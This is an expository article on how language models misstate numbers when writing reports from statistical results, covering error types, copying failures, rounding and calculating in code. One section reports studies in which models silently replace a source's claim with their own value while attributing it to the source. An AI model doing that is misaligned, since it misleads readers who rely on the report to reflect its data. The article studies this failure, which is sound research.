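# Numerical accuracy in reports that language models write from statistical output under strict formats

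## From statistical results to a written report, and the ways a number can be wrong

Data-to-text generation is the branch of natural language processing that turns structured data, such as a table of match scores or a series of weather readings, into readable prose. When *Building Natural Language Generation Systems* (Reiter, 1996) described the field, its systems mostly helped people write routine documents such as business letters and weather reports. Large language models now draft scientific and clinical reports too, often from finished statistics. In those cases, an analyst has already run the regressions and counted the events, and the model only has to write up the results in a prescribed format. The report can still contain wrong numbers even when its format is perfect.

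A language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that extends a text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word, a punctuation mark or a short run of digits. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Sampling means picking the next token at random according to those probabilities, appending it and repeating. The model generates a figure such as 14.8 in the same way as the words around it, and no separate step copies the figure from a table unless a developer adds one. Because sampling is random, two runs on identical results can yield different reports. *Provenance Before Prose* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one run including a finding that another leaves out, or wording the same effect more strongly.

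The source record is the set of structured, already computed results that the model writes from. One example is the record of an invented trial, in which "events" are unwelcome outcomes such as hospital admissions.

```json
{
  "treatment": {"patients": 412, "events": 61, "rate_percent": 14.8},
  "control":   {"patients": 405, "events": 84, "rate_percent": 20.7},
  "difference_unadjusted": {
    "control_minus_treatment_points": 5.9,
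    "interval_95": [0.7, 11.2],
    "p_value": 0.026
  },
  "difference_age_adjusted": {
    "control_minus_treatment_points": 3.1,
    "interval_95": [-2.0, 8.2]
  }
}
```

The event rate was 5.9 percentage points lower with treatment. The 95% interval gives the range of true differences that are reasonably compatible with the data, here 0.7 to 11.2 points. The p-value of 0.026 means that, if treatment made no difference, a gap at least this large would turn up by chance in about 26 trials out of 1,000. Once the analysis accounts for the patients' ages, the difference shrinks to 3.1 points, and its interval runs from −2.0 (treatment slightly worse) to 8.2, which includes zero. A good report needs both results, because the age-adjusted one makes the treatment look much less promising.

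Such a report has numeric fidelity if every number in it agrees with the source record in value, unit, subject, period and meaning. This requires much more than satisfying a schema, which is a machine-readable description of the fields and data types an output must contain. For this trial, a schema might require a field `treatment_rate` that holds a number and a field `conclusion` that holds text. Software can enforce the schema during generation through constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break the format, but 14.8 and 41.8 would both satisfy the schema, whichever is correct.

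### Five steps from record to report

A person or a program first has to select the findings. If the format limits the summary to one sentence, there may be room for only one of the two differences, and choosing 5.9 over 3.1 determines most of the message before the writing begins.

A report may also include derived figures, which are calculated from the record but do not appear in it. For example, readers of medical reports often want the relative reduction, which is the drop as a share of the control group's rate. This is 28.6% when calculated from the raw counts but 28.5% when calculated from the rounded rates, so even correct arithmetic can produce a mismatch.

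The writer next decides what each finding means, a step that is easy to overlook because little of it shows in the report. The record stores a positive 5.9, which favours the treatment only because the field subtracts treatment from control and because events are bad. If an event were a recovery, the same record would count against the treatment. The writer must also decide how much credit the treatment deserves, given what happens to the difference after adjusting for age.

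Wording comes after that, and it can undo the earlier steps even when the digits stay the same. "Was lower with treatment" describes a comparison, "treatment cut" is a causal claim, and "the trial demonstrates" also conveys a good deal of confidence.

Last, the text has to fit the format's headings, word limits, decimal places and required fields. These requirements can affect what the report includes. For example, a schema with a single numerical field called `effect` leaves no place for the adjusted difference except in the free text.

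Older data-to-text systems gave most of this work to separate modules. *Natural Language Generation* (2025) lists the six parts of the division that Ehud Reiter and Robert Dale set out in 2000. Content determination decides what information to communicate, and document structuring decides how to group and order it. Lexicalisation chooses the words and constructions, and referring expression generation chooses the names and phrases for the things under discussion. Aggregation maps the pieces of information onto sentences and paragraphs, and realisation converts the resulting abstract representation into text.

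Gatt and Krahmer's (2017) *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* describes how developers usually grouped these tasks into a pipeline of three modules. A text planner handles selection and structure, a sentence planner handles phrasing, and a realiser handles grammar. Neither list clearly covers calculating derived figures or interpreting results, and Reiter later added stages before text planning.

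The text planner passes the realiser a text plan, a structured representation of the messages that the document will convey. The figures have been chosen before the realiser runs, and a programmer can inspect the plan. A faulty rule might still print the control rate where the treatment rate belongs, but it will do so in every report, which makes the fault easier to notice and repair.

That separation disappeared gradually. Fan and colleagues recount that earlier neural systems had already learned to select and word content jointly from structured records. When a language model receives the record and instructions in one request and returns a complete report, it carries out all five steps in the same stream of tokens. It produces no text plan to inspect unless a developer asks for one. If the report contains 3.1 where 5.9 should be, a reader cannot tell from the text alone whether the error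 arose in selecting the content or in wording it.

### Eight kinds of error

Each sentence in the table below could appear in a report on the invented trial. Most of them read perfectly well.

| Error | Sentence in the report | What the record supports |
|---|---|---|
| Altered digit | "Events occurred in 61 of 421 treated patients." | 61 of 412 |
| Invented number | "Over a median follow-up of 18 months, treated patients had fewer events." | Fewer events; the record has no follow-up time |
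| Swapped group | "The event rate was 20.7% with treatment and 14.8% with control." | 14.8% with treatment, 20.7% with control |
| Wrong arithmetic | "The event rate was 40% lower with treatment than with control." | 28.6% lower |
| Percent for percentage points | "The event rate was 5.9% lower with treatment than with control." | 5.9 percentage points lower |
| Reversed direction | "The event rate was 5.9 percentage points higher with treatment." | 5.9 percentage points lower |
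| Scope error | "Independently of age, treatment lowers the event rate by 5.9 percentage points." | 5.9 points before adjustment for age, 3.1 after it |
| Misleading omission | "After adjustment for age, the event rate was 3.1 percentage points lower with treatment." | The same difference, with an interval of −2.0 to 8.2 |

The 40% figure comes from dividing the difference by the treatment rate instead of the control rate, which overstates the effect. Confusing percentage points with percent understates it. A fall of 5.9% from 20.7% would leave a rate of about 19.5%, but the actual rate was 14.8%.

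A report can reverse the direction of a result even when every digit is correct. *Improving Factual Accuracy of Neural Table-to-Text Output* (2024) gives a real example from a system that wrote sentences from tables. The system wrote that a candidate named Ling won a 2016 senate race against Josh Newman with 49.6 percent of the vote, but according to the table Ling lost. The study's annotation guidelines classify this as a word error rather than a number error, and they list "won", "defeated" and "lost" among the words that are often wrong.

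A scope error is a correct number used to support a broader or different claim than the analysis allows. The sentence in the table presents the unadjusted difference as if it were adjusted for age, which is possible only because the adjusted result has been left out. Fan and colleagues work with a more extreme example. Their data compare brain connectivity in obese and normal-weight people, and the main analysis finds 10,041 connections that differ between the groups. Only 8 remain after adjustment for body mass index, which the researchers had used to assign the group labels. A report that presented the 10,041 connections as evidence of an independent obesity effect would seriously misstate the finding, even though the number is correct.

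Unlike the others, the last sentence in the table is true, but it misleads because it omits the interval. Without the interval, a reader will probably take 3.1 points as a smaller but confirmed benefit. No report can include everything in its record, so deciding what to omit takes judgment. Omitting the p-value would do little harm if the report kept the interval, but omitting the only evidence that the effect may be zero does a lot of harm.

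### Contradicting the record and adding to it

Researchers commonly classify unfaithful output by how it relates to the source. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) calls a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the source and extrinsic if the source can neither confirm nor refute it. In its data-to-text example, a basketball report, the table gave the Houston Rockets 18 wins and 5 losses, but the generated text gave their record as 18-4, which is an intrinsic hallucination. Another generated sentence said Houston had won two straight games and six of the last seven, which is extrinsic because the table had no information about either claim.

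In the trial, the altered digit, swapped group, wrong unit and reversed direction all contradict the record. The 18 months of follow-up is an addition, and it might be true, since Ji and colleagues point out that extrinsic content sometimes comes from correct outside knowledge. But in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, Thomson and Reiter (2020) asked annotators to mark statements they could not check, and with the neural systems they evaluated, such statements usually seemed to be errors.

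Numeric fidelity concerns agreement with the record, not with the world, so it rules out unsupported additions even if they are true. Ji and colleagues make the same distinction between faithfulness, which is consistency with the source provided, and factuality, which is consistency with world knowledge. If the analyst had typed 61 for 16, a report with full numeric fidelity would repeat the mistake.

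This distinction is harder to apply to derived figures. The figure 28.6% follows from the counts and 40% contradicts them, but only redoing the division shows this. Neither figure appears in any field of the record, so comparing the report with the fields alone would make both look like additions.

Scope errors and misleading omissions are even harder to fit into the scheme, because every number in the report may appear in the record under the right label. Fan and colleagues call it "statistical claim distortion" when a report changes the claim, even if all its numbers and terms come from the source. Some annotation schemes can record such errors. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026), for example, uses separate labels for facts that contradict the data, facts that can't be checked against the data, and facts that mislead in context, with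 a fourth label for everything else.

### Wrong numbers and fabricated citations

Most of the publicised failures of AI-assisted reports in 2025 and 2026 involved false citations or quotations rather than wrong numbers. Fortune (2025) reported that a 237-page Deloitte study for the Australian government cited academic papers that do not exist and quoted a passage that was not in the court judgment it cited. *Chasing the Hallucinations*, by GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI text and false references, counted only five citations that pointed accurately to real sources among the 45 in a KPMG report from October 2025. Constantin (2026), in *PwC is the latest Big Four firm caught publishing AI slop*, described fake footnotes in PwC's Middle East reports. The cause of such errors is not always settled. According to Tech Times UK's *Accenture's AI Report Contained 31 Fake Citations*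 (2026), Accenture attributed the errors in one of three flagged papers to human error and found no evidence that AI had caused them.

A fabricated citation points to a document that does not exist, which a reader can discover by searching for it. In the trial report, the source exists and the model received it, but the error is in how the text uses it. Deleting every false footnote from a report would not change any of the eight sentences in the table.

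Well-documented public cases of wrong figures are harder to find, but one occurred in Hawaiʻi in the summer of 2026. The economist Michael Roberts had published a report arguing that Oʻahu needed no new power plants and should invest in solar. According to Civil Beat (2026), the report gave the price of large solar farms as 8 to 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, which was the 2018 price; the current price was 21 to 23 cents. Roberts issued a correction that contained a worse mistake. It described contract prices for mainland solar with storage as "flat to falling" between 2018 and 2024, when they had doubled.

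According to Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *UHERO fellow admits error in energy report came from AI* (2026), Roberts took the statement from an AI assistant's faulty summary of a Berkeley Lab study and did not check it, because it looked right. He withdrew the report on July 7 but still expected its main conclusion to hold. The case is similar to the trial example, except that the assistant was summarising a published study rather than a structured record. The error was a reversal of direction, which a check that compared only digits would have missed.

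## Why models misstate numbers they have been given

A language model copies a number from its prompt the same way it writes any other text, by predicting one token at a time. If the treatment group's event rate is in the prompt as 14.8, the model has to choose the right token at each step to reproduce it in the trial report. The right token is usually far more probable than any other. When the model chooses a wrong token, either it has copied from the wrong place in the source or something it learned in training has made another value more likely.

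### How a model copies a number

A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, treats a number like any other string of characters. Some tokenizers split numbers into single digits, while others take up to three digits at a time. The second kind would turn 14.8 into "14", "." and "8", and the 10,041 connections in Fan and colleagues' brain data into "10", "," and "041". After "10" and the comma, any of the thousand possible three-digit groups would be equally grammatical.

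Words are easier to copy than numbers because the surrounding words rule out most mistakes. In *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026), Haque, Gupta and colleagues compare copying a list of long decimals to copying random bits, because the surrounding digits don't help the model recover from a wrong one. They also cite research suggesting that some models represent numbers digit by digit, which would help explain why a miscopied number tends to have a wrong digit instead of being slightly too high or too low. Tokenizers do split numbers, but it is an inference that this causes copying errors. Testing it would require comparing models that differ only in their tokenizer, which Haque and colleagues did not do.

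Copying is possible because of attention. At every step, this part of the network gives each earlier token a weight and mixes in information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. For the model to write the "14" of 14.8, the units that do the copying must put most of their weight on the "14" stored under `treatment`.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) describes work by Sun and colleagues (2025), who identified two faults inside the network and confirmed that they cause errors. In one, the units that copy from the prompt fail to retain what they attended to. In the other, layers that store learned facts overwrite the copied content. Sun and colleagues studied answers based on retrieved documents, so it is a reasonable extrapolation that the same faults corrupt figures from a statistical table.

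Long tables also make it harder for a model to pick out the right number. The trial record has two fields named `rate_percent`, distinguished only by the group name above each. In a table with 40 rows, 40 cells share each column heading and look much alike. If part of the attention weight falls on the row above the correct one, the digits in that row become more probable, and the report may give a real number for the wrong group.

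In a related argument about long outputs, Haque and colleagues say that a language model must work out again at each step which items it has already written, whereas a program printing a list keeps a counter. They say this gets harder as similar items accumulate, and cite theoretical work on "over-squashing", in which many earlier tokens come to have almost no influence on the next prediction. Their experiment did not test this explanation, though it is plausible. The experiment also could not have detected a swapped row, because its numbers had no labels.

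Training does not make exact copying a special priority either. In the main stage of training, developers adjust the model to reduce its average loss over a very large body of text:

L = −(1/T) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here T is the number of tokens, and p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a report runs to 800 tokens and the model gives the "14" in 14.8 a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.99. The average loss rises by less than 0.001. It would rise by the same amount if the model gave "fell" a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.99, even where "dropped" would also be correct. The formula has no term for whether the whole report is correct, and even a small chance of error per token adds up over a long output.

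Haque and colleagues suspect that later training makes copying errors more likely, because it rewards helpful and concise answers, and a model that has learned to be concise may shorten a long list. They did not test this. Nothing in the loss function guarantees exact copying, but experiments are needed to measure how often copying fails.

### Long lists and large numbers

Haque and colleagues gave 11 open models a list of 100, 300 or 500 decimals and asked for Python code containing every one of them. The models had between 3 billion and 236 billion parameters. Each decimal had 28 digits, as in 56745205.12641613782888039275. One version of the prompt asked only for a variable per number, and the other also asked for code to add the numbers up. A program then searched the output for each number as an exact string.

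| Numbers in the list | Runs | Runs with every number present | Average share of numbers present | Runs with no number present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,200 | 909 | 63.46% | not reported |
| 300 | 2,200 | 0 | 15.65% | 45.19% |
| 500 | 2,200 | 0 | 7.12% | 56.50% |

Models differed widely, which the averages do not show. With 100 numbers, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b was perfect in every run, and the small Llama 3.2 3B was perfect in 94.5% of them. Mistral Large, with 123 billion parameters, was never perfect. Results also varied widely between runs of the same model. With 300 numbers, the median run of gpt-oss-20b contained 214 of them, yet a quarter of its runs contained none.

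A small, constant chance of error on each number cannot explain the collapse in accuracy. gpt-oss-20b copied 100 numbers perfectly in about 99% of runs. At a constant error rate, it should have copied 300 perfectly in about 97% of runs, but it never copied all 300 correctly. Haque and colleagues interpret results like this as a sign that copying itself becomes less reliable as the list grows.

Something may also have cut the outputs short, a possibility the paper acknowledges it cannot exclude. The best run contained 269 numbers when the list had 300 and 271 when it had 500, so the model probably hit a length limit at about 270. Depending on the tokenizer, each decimal takes roughly 11 to 29 tokens, so 500 of them need between 5,500 and 14,500 tokens before counting any variable names. An output limit would not explain the many runs with no correct numbers. A prompt limit might, if it removed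 part of the list or the instructions, but the paper does not settle this because its analysis did not include the raw outputs.

The checking program also did not distinguish between a number with one wrong digit, a rounded number and a missing number. The study is therefore good evidence that long transcriptions are incomplete, but much weaker evidence about how often models miscopy digits, for example by writing 421 for 412.

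In *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Shrestha, Kim and Ross (2025) used a tool they call GSM-Ranges to replace the numbers in 100 school-level word problems with random ones from progressively higher ranges. The wording and the required reasoning stayed the same. To solve a problem, a model first has to restate its numbers correctly, and the researchers counted how often models failed to do this, such as by writing 13,337,042 for 1,337,042. They checked 100 randomly chosen answers from each of nine models at each of the three highest ranges.

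| Range of the numbers | Answers checked | Answers with a copying error |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 900 | 0 |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 900 | 2 |
| 1 million to 10 million | 900 | 7 |

Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, produced six of the nine errors, while GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo produced none. Shrestha and colleagues did not count these errors for numbers below 10,000, but models probably copy 412 at least as reliably as 41,200. Calculation errors were far more common in the same experiment.

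They also ran o3-mini, a model that reasons at length before answering, on 600 problems across all six ranges. The copying count did not include it, but only 3 of its 600 answers were wrong because of miscalculation or miscopying alone, so its copying errors were probably rare too.

The two experiments are less contradictory than they look, because a word problem contains a handful of whole numbers with at most seven or eight digits, while the transcription task had hundreds of numbers with 28 digits each. A one-page report on the invented trial is much closer to the word problem. It might contain 20 figures, nearly all with two or three digits, so copying errors should be rare. A wrong number in such a report is more likely to come from a mistake in choosing a field, interpreting it or calculating from it. Copying errors could still matter to someone producing thousands of reports, because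 finding no errors in 900 answers is compatible with a true error rate of about one in 300.

Long reports are harder to judge. An appendix that reproduces 500 table cells has as many items as the longest list in the transcription study. But if each cell has three digits, the appendix has only 1,500 digits, fewer than the 2,800 in the list of 100 numbers that gpt-oss-120b copied perfectly every time. Haque and colleagues varied the number of items but kept the number of digits in each the same, so we can't tell from their results whether the number of items or the number of digits matters. Neither experiment used a labelled table, which is what most statistical reports work from. A long table written out by a model may be missing rows even if the first page is correct, so it is safest not to assume the table is complete.

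### When the record contradicts what the model has learned

A model can also find the right cell and still write something else. Suppose the trial had tested a widely used drug and the record showed that the drug raised the event rate by 5.9 points. If nearly all published text about the drug describes it as lowering the rate, training will have made the model more likely to write "lower" where the correct word is "higher".

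*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with FaithConflict, a dataset of 940 pairs of short documents. Each document is written as if it reported the conclusion of a large study, and the two in a pair differ only in the claim. In one pair, the first document correctly gives the integral of x² from 1 to 4 as 21, and the second gives it as 5.

The researchers asked 22 checkpoints (versions of models saved at particular stages of training) to summarise every document in one sentence. A separate language model then judged whether each summary reported the claim as the document stated it. On a sample of 100 summaries, its verdicts on this question always matched the majority of five human annotators. A model that simply reports its source should do equally well on both halves of a pair. The FaithGap is the percentage of faithful summaries for the accepted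 claims minus the percentage for the contradictory ones.

Every checkpoint had a positive gap, from 3.8 percentage points to 32.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These overall figures are weak evidence about statistical reports because much of the dataset consists of social stereotypes and health or scientific misinformation, where the average gap was 30.7 points. The average was 16.8 points for mathematical and factual claims together, and −0.4, effectively zero, for contested historical, political and scientific questions.

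The causes also seem to differ. When Zahraei and colleagues retrained a model without safety examples, it reported sensitive claims more faithfully but mathematical and factual claims slightly less so. They conclude that the gap in mathematics and facts comes mainly from learned knowledge, not safety training.

Even 16.8 points overstates the risk that a summary will change a number, because a summary also counted as unfaithful if it kept the figure but wrote that the study "claims" a result the document called confirmed, or if it added a correction. The dangerous case is a silent inversion, in which the summary replaces the claim and attributes the replacement to the source. In the judging instructions' example, a document gives a probability of 0.9 and the summary says the study confirmed 0.14. GPT-4o made silent inversions for 6.5% of the contradictory mathematical and factual documents,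 and one version of the open model Tulu 3 did so for 10.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 added a visible correction for 23.4% of these documents.

Zahraei and colleagues classified the reasoning that three models wrote before summarising, and reported the results for mathematics and facts separately. The table shows how these models handled the contradictory documents, of which 52 were factual and 196 were mathematical.

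| Model | Factual claim reported unchanged | Mathematical claim reported unchanged | Mathematical claim changed or softened, with no mention in the reasoning | Mathematical problem solved afresh and the model's own answer reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 6.1% |
| GPT-4o | 40.4% | 57.1% | 23.0% | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 32.7% | 62.8% | 25.5% | 0.5% |

In most of its remaining reasoning on the mathematical documents, Claude either said it would flag the claim as false (44.9%) or argued that the document was untrustworthy (46.9%). More reasoning may not protect the figures (see the last column), because a model that works out the right answer itself may report that answer instead of the one in the source.

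It is unclear how far this applies to a statistical record. The false claims in FaithConflict contradicted arithmetic or common knowledge, whereas no model can know in advance how many patients in a new trial went to hospital. The near-zero gap on contested questions suggests that the pull is weak when a model has no settled answer. If so, most figures in a new dataset should be fairly safe, and the ones to check are those that contradict a well-known value. None of the documents was a table of results, so this is an inference from the pattern across categories.

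Telling models to stick to the source helps somewhat. Zahraei and colleagues told 15 of the models to report only what the document stated and to add no knowledge or judgement of their own. The median improvement across all categories was 8.8 points, but several models did worse with the instruction than without it. In one of them, Gemma 3 12B, the instruction suppressed the disclaimers that had let the model report a claim faithfully while disagreeing with it.

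In another experiment, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (*MemoReason*, 2026) tested whether models fall back on the specific facts they remember. They started with 100 introductions to Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, with 12 questions about each. They then made ten fictitious versions of every text by replacing the names, dates and numbers while keeping the structure. Rules kept the replacements consistent, so that, for example, the dead and injured still added up to the total casualties.

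All nine models tested were less accurate on the fictitious versions, by 1.3 to 5.3 percentage points overall. The simplest questions, which only required finding a stated fact, are the closest to copying from a record. When the replacement changed the correct answer to such a question, accuracy fell by 1.9 to 9.3 points, a statistically significant drop for six of the nine models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 3.1 points, which could be chance.

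Yet the wrong answers were rarely facts the models had remembered. Only 1.0% to 3.2% of wrong answers to questions that required reasoning matched the real-world fact, as did at most 1.0% of those to simple questions. To test whether the unfamiliar names had stopped the models from recalling the facts, Tighidet and colleagues ran four models on texts that kept the real names and changed only the numbers and dates, which is much like giving a model new figures about a well-known company. Still, only about 2% to 3% of the errors reproduced the real value.

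It is well established that familiar material makes these tasks easier, but the experiment gives little support to the idea that models recite remembered figures. It does not rule out that models replace surprising figures with more ordinary ones. If a model had changed 41% to 14%, for example, the test would have counted this as recall only if 14% was the true value. Tighidet and colleagues do not claim to know what produces the errors.

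Jeripity Venkata's own experiment also suggests that models trust the source they are given. It used 450 questions about facts such as who directed a film, each preceded by one sentence that gave a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. Llama 4 Maverick followed it less often, for 72% of the best-known facts. In a smaller test on 100 questions, all five models in the study followed the document essentially 100% of the time when they were told to answer only from it.

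Part of the disagreement with FaithConflict comes from the scoring. Jeripity Venkata's program looked for the supplied name in the answer, so it would count "according to the document, the director was David Nutter" as following the document, while FaithConflict's judge would mark the same hedge as unfaithful. The strength of the learned knowledge probably matters too, since a model has much better grounds for rejecting a false integral than an unexpected film director. Jeripity Venkata's questions were about names, so the near-perfect rates may not hold exactly for numbers. Still, models deferred most when they were given one record and told to use it, as they usually are when writing reports.

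That deference weakened when the model had already answered the question. Jeripity Venkata had each model answer from its own knowledge, then showed it the contradictory sentence later in the same conversation. The rate of switching to the new answer fell to 84.0% for GPT-5.5 and 53.4% for DeepSeek V3. Models were least likely to switch on well-known facts. Claude switched for 95.3% of the most obscure facts but only 71.7% of the most familiar. An analyst sets up much the same conflict by asking a model what effect a drug usually has and then pasting in the trial record.

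## Derived figures: calculation in prose and calculation in code

A complete record can still lack figures that readers expect. The trial record holds both event rates and the difference between them, 5.9 points, but that difference means little to a reader who doesn't know the starting rate. Someone summarising the trial would therefore be tempted to write that the rate was "more than a quarter lower" with treatment. No field contains that fraction, so a model that writes the phrase has done a calculation nobody requested. Phrases like "nearly doubled", "one in seven" and "most patients" also involve unrequested arithmetic.

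Reports written by people contain many derived figures. For *FAITH* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025), financial experts examined 1,124 figures in the annual reports of nine companies. The tables and nearby sentences were enough to work out 300 of them, and 88 of those 300 needed a calculation. Models learn from reports like these, which may explain why they add calculated figures of their own. *EpiNarrate* (2026), which presents a system for summarising epidemic projections, uses the term "untraceable arithmetic" for numbers that no source row can confirm. A reader cannot tell from the sentence whether the model invented such a number or calculated it correctly without showing how.

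### The same reduction, rounded two ways

The trial's relative reduction is 28.6% when calculated from the counts but 28.5% when calculated from the recorded rates, because those rates are rounded. The 14.8 could be anything from 14.75 to 14.85, and the 20.7 anything from 20.65 to 20.75, so from the rates alone the reduction could be between 28.1% and 28.9%.

A tenth of a point hardly matters here, but rounding error grows quickly when two rates are close together. Rates of 2.1% and 1.9% give a relative reduction of 9.5%, yet the unrounded rates could give anything from about 5% to 14%.

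Rounding twice can also cause errors. If a program stores a figure rounded to 28.5 and a later step needs a whole number, Python's built-in rounding function returns 28, because it rounds exact halves to the nearest even number. Excel's ROUND function returns 29, which is also the result of calculating from the counts and rounding once.

A correct report therefore needs a rounding rule as well as correct arithmetic. A workable rule is to fix the number of decimal places in advance, calculate from the least rounded values in the record, and round once at the end. Under this rule the report should give 28.6%, and 28.5% is a harmless error. If the record had contained only the rounded rates, "more than a quarter" would be safer than any figure with a decimal.

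Rounding can also hide mistakes in the source. In *FINVERBENCH*, Panda (2026) planted errors in companies' financial statements and asked models to find them. The one model that raised no false alarms caught every error in the exact statements, but only 79.0% when the statements used realistic rounding.

### Calculating from a company's tables

Zhang and colleagues tested how well models reproduce the figures that people put in reports. They hid one number at a time in the management discussion of a company's annual report, then gave the model the tables, the text introducing them and the sentences on either side of the missing number. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering, so the test measured calculation in prose.

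The researchers sorted the hidden numbers into four types. A direct lookup takes the number from a single table cell. A comparative calculation uses one quantity at different times or in different categories, such as a year-on-year change. A bivariate calculation combines two quantities, such as a profit margin. A multivariate calculation needs at least three quantities or a sequence of steps.

The pilot set was the 300 numbers that the experts had judged answerable. Experts also assigned the types. The main set had 2,406 numbers from 453 companies in the S&P 500 index of large US firms. The table shows the percentage of numbers that each model recovered, for four of the 16 models.

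| Model | Set | Direct lookup | Comparative | Bivariate | Multivariate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Pilot | 96.7 | 91.4 | 95.5 | 75.0 |
| | Main | 91.8 | 94.0 | 96.3 | 90.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Pilot | 96.2 | 93.1 | 81.8 | 37.5 |
| | Main | 97.0 | 82.6 | 94.1 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | Pilot | 93.9 | 87.9 | 72.7 | 37.5 |
| | Main | 91.1 | 90.4 | 77.8 | 30.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Pilot | 66.0 | 36.2 | 31.8 | 0.0 |
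| | Main | 34.7 | 40.9 | 53.3 | 10.0 |

In the pilot set, accuracy generally falls as the calculation gets more complicated. The main set shows no such steady decline, and Gemini did better on most calculations there than on lookups. The way the researchers built the main set may be part of the reason. They kept a number only if Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 all judged it answerable, which probably removed some hard cases, and they assigned the calculation types by a vote among the models that got the number right.

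The pilot labels are more trustworthy, but the multivariate scores come from only eight cases in the pilot and ten in the main set. A pilot score of 37.5% means three right answers. Claude's main-set results also contain a mistake somewhere, because the four scores in the table imply an overall accuracy of about 92%, but the paper reports 95.6%.

That 95.6% is Claude's overall score, but Panda later cites it as the accuracy of top models on simple lookups and says that accuracy falls to nearly zero on multivariate calculations. Gemini, however, recovered nine of the ten multivariate numbers in the main set.

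Many of the weaker models' errors involved scale, such as writing "$150" for "$150 million". Correcting these alone would raise Llama's accuracy from 37.0% to 57.7%. In other cases, models chose the wrong calculation. In one sentence, an investment fund bought 90% of a venture for a hidden amount, and the venture bought a shopping centre for $62.1 million. GPT-4.1 and Claude took 90% of the shopping centre's price and answered $55.9 million. The multiplication was correct, but the answer was wrong because a mortgage had paid for much of the building.

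Gemini worked out the total mortgage debt, $39.7 million, from two figures in the table: the company's $7.2 million share of the debt and its 18.1% ownership. It then subtracted the debt from the price and took 90% of the remainder to get $20.2 million, the figure in the original report.

However, 7.2 divided by 0.181 is 39.8 to one decimal place, and using the unrounded result in the rest of the calculation gives $20.1 million. The scoring rule rounds both figures to the precision of the coarser one before comparing them, so it would have marked the more exact calculation wrong. For the same reason, 29% would count as a match for 28.6% in the trial report, but 28.5% would not.

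### Handing the arithmetic to an interpreter

When a model calculates in prose without writing out the intermediate steps, it has to produce the first digit of the answer before it has worked out the rest. The alternative is for the model to write a short program and for an interpreter, the software that runs the program, to do the arithmetic:

```python
control = 84 / 405
treatment = 61 / 412
reduction = round(100 * (control - treatment) / control, 1)  # 28.6
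```

In two prompting techniques from 2023, Program-Aided Language Models (PAL) and Program of Thoughts, the model writes code for a calculation and an interpreter runs it. The model still has to choose the right inputs and put them in the right places, but it doesn't have to predict the digits of the result.

Liu and Ran (2026), in *Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning*, measured how much calculating in code helps as problems get harder. They wrote 2,000 arithmetic word problems with numbers of three to six digits and two to six operations. Each model answered once in prose and once in Lean, a programming language better known for checking proofs. They turned off the models' longer internal reasoning. Each table cell shows the number of correct answers out of 100.

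| Model | Method | 3 digits, 2 operations | 3 digits, 6 operations | 6 digits, 2 operations | 6 digits, 6 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Prose | 99 | 97 | 95 | 76 |
| | Code | 99 | 96 | 100 | 94 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Prose | 99 | 87 | 73 | 21 |
| | Code | 100 | 95 | 100 | 92 |

The relative reduction in the trial uses two- and three-digit counts and four operations, which puts it towards the left of the table, where code helps little. The comparison is inexact because the problems in the table involved no division. For totals in the hundreds of thousands, such as national statistics, code would help much more.

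Smaller models have difficulty even with single calculations. In *FinVeriQA*, Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues (2026) gave three models financial calculations such as margins and growth rates and asked for only the final number, which left no room for written working. Mistral-7B got 29 of 100 right, and Ministral 3 8B got 72. GPT-5, set to minimal reasoning, got 49 of the first 50. The paper also lists Python at 100%, but that score was all but guaranteed because Python supplied the reference answers.

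Many of the errors would have changed the message of a report. Mistral-7B turned a fall of 9.44% into a rise of 6.83%. Whenever Ministral got a change wrong, it had dropped the minus sign, so that −11.30 became 11.30.

For stronger models, the advantage of code nearly disappears. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared direct answers with answers from Python code on 436 problems from atmospheric science textbooks. Among models able to write working programs, the two methods scored within about three points of each other. The best configuration, GPT-5.5 with reasoning, scored 97.6% using code. The test accepted answers within 5% of the correct value, so it would have accepted any figure from about 27.2% to 30.0% for the relative reduction in the trial.

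The best models of late 2026 can handle calculations much harder than any in a typical statistical report. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert up to about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them. The researchers initially marked several of those 49 answers wrong, then found that the errors were in the human solutions.

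GPT-6 Astra could search the web and run its own scripts. In a second test, it could still run scripts but had no web access, and it solved 46. The experiment therefore shows how well a model calculates with tools, but provides little evidence of how well it does arithmetic in prose. Still, a model this capable is very unlikely to get the 28.6% figure wrong by dividing incorrectly.

An evaluation by the research company Mathematica seems to show a much larger benefit from code. *Trusting your LLM* (Dotter and Shao, 2026) describes 35 questions based on detailed records from the American Community Survey, a large US census survey. Some questions asked for population estimates and others for causal effects. Models made large errors when they could only reason, and did much better when they could run code.

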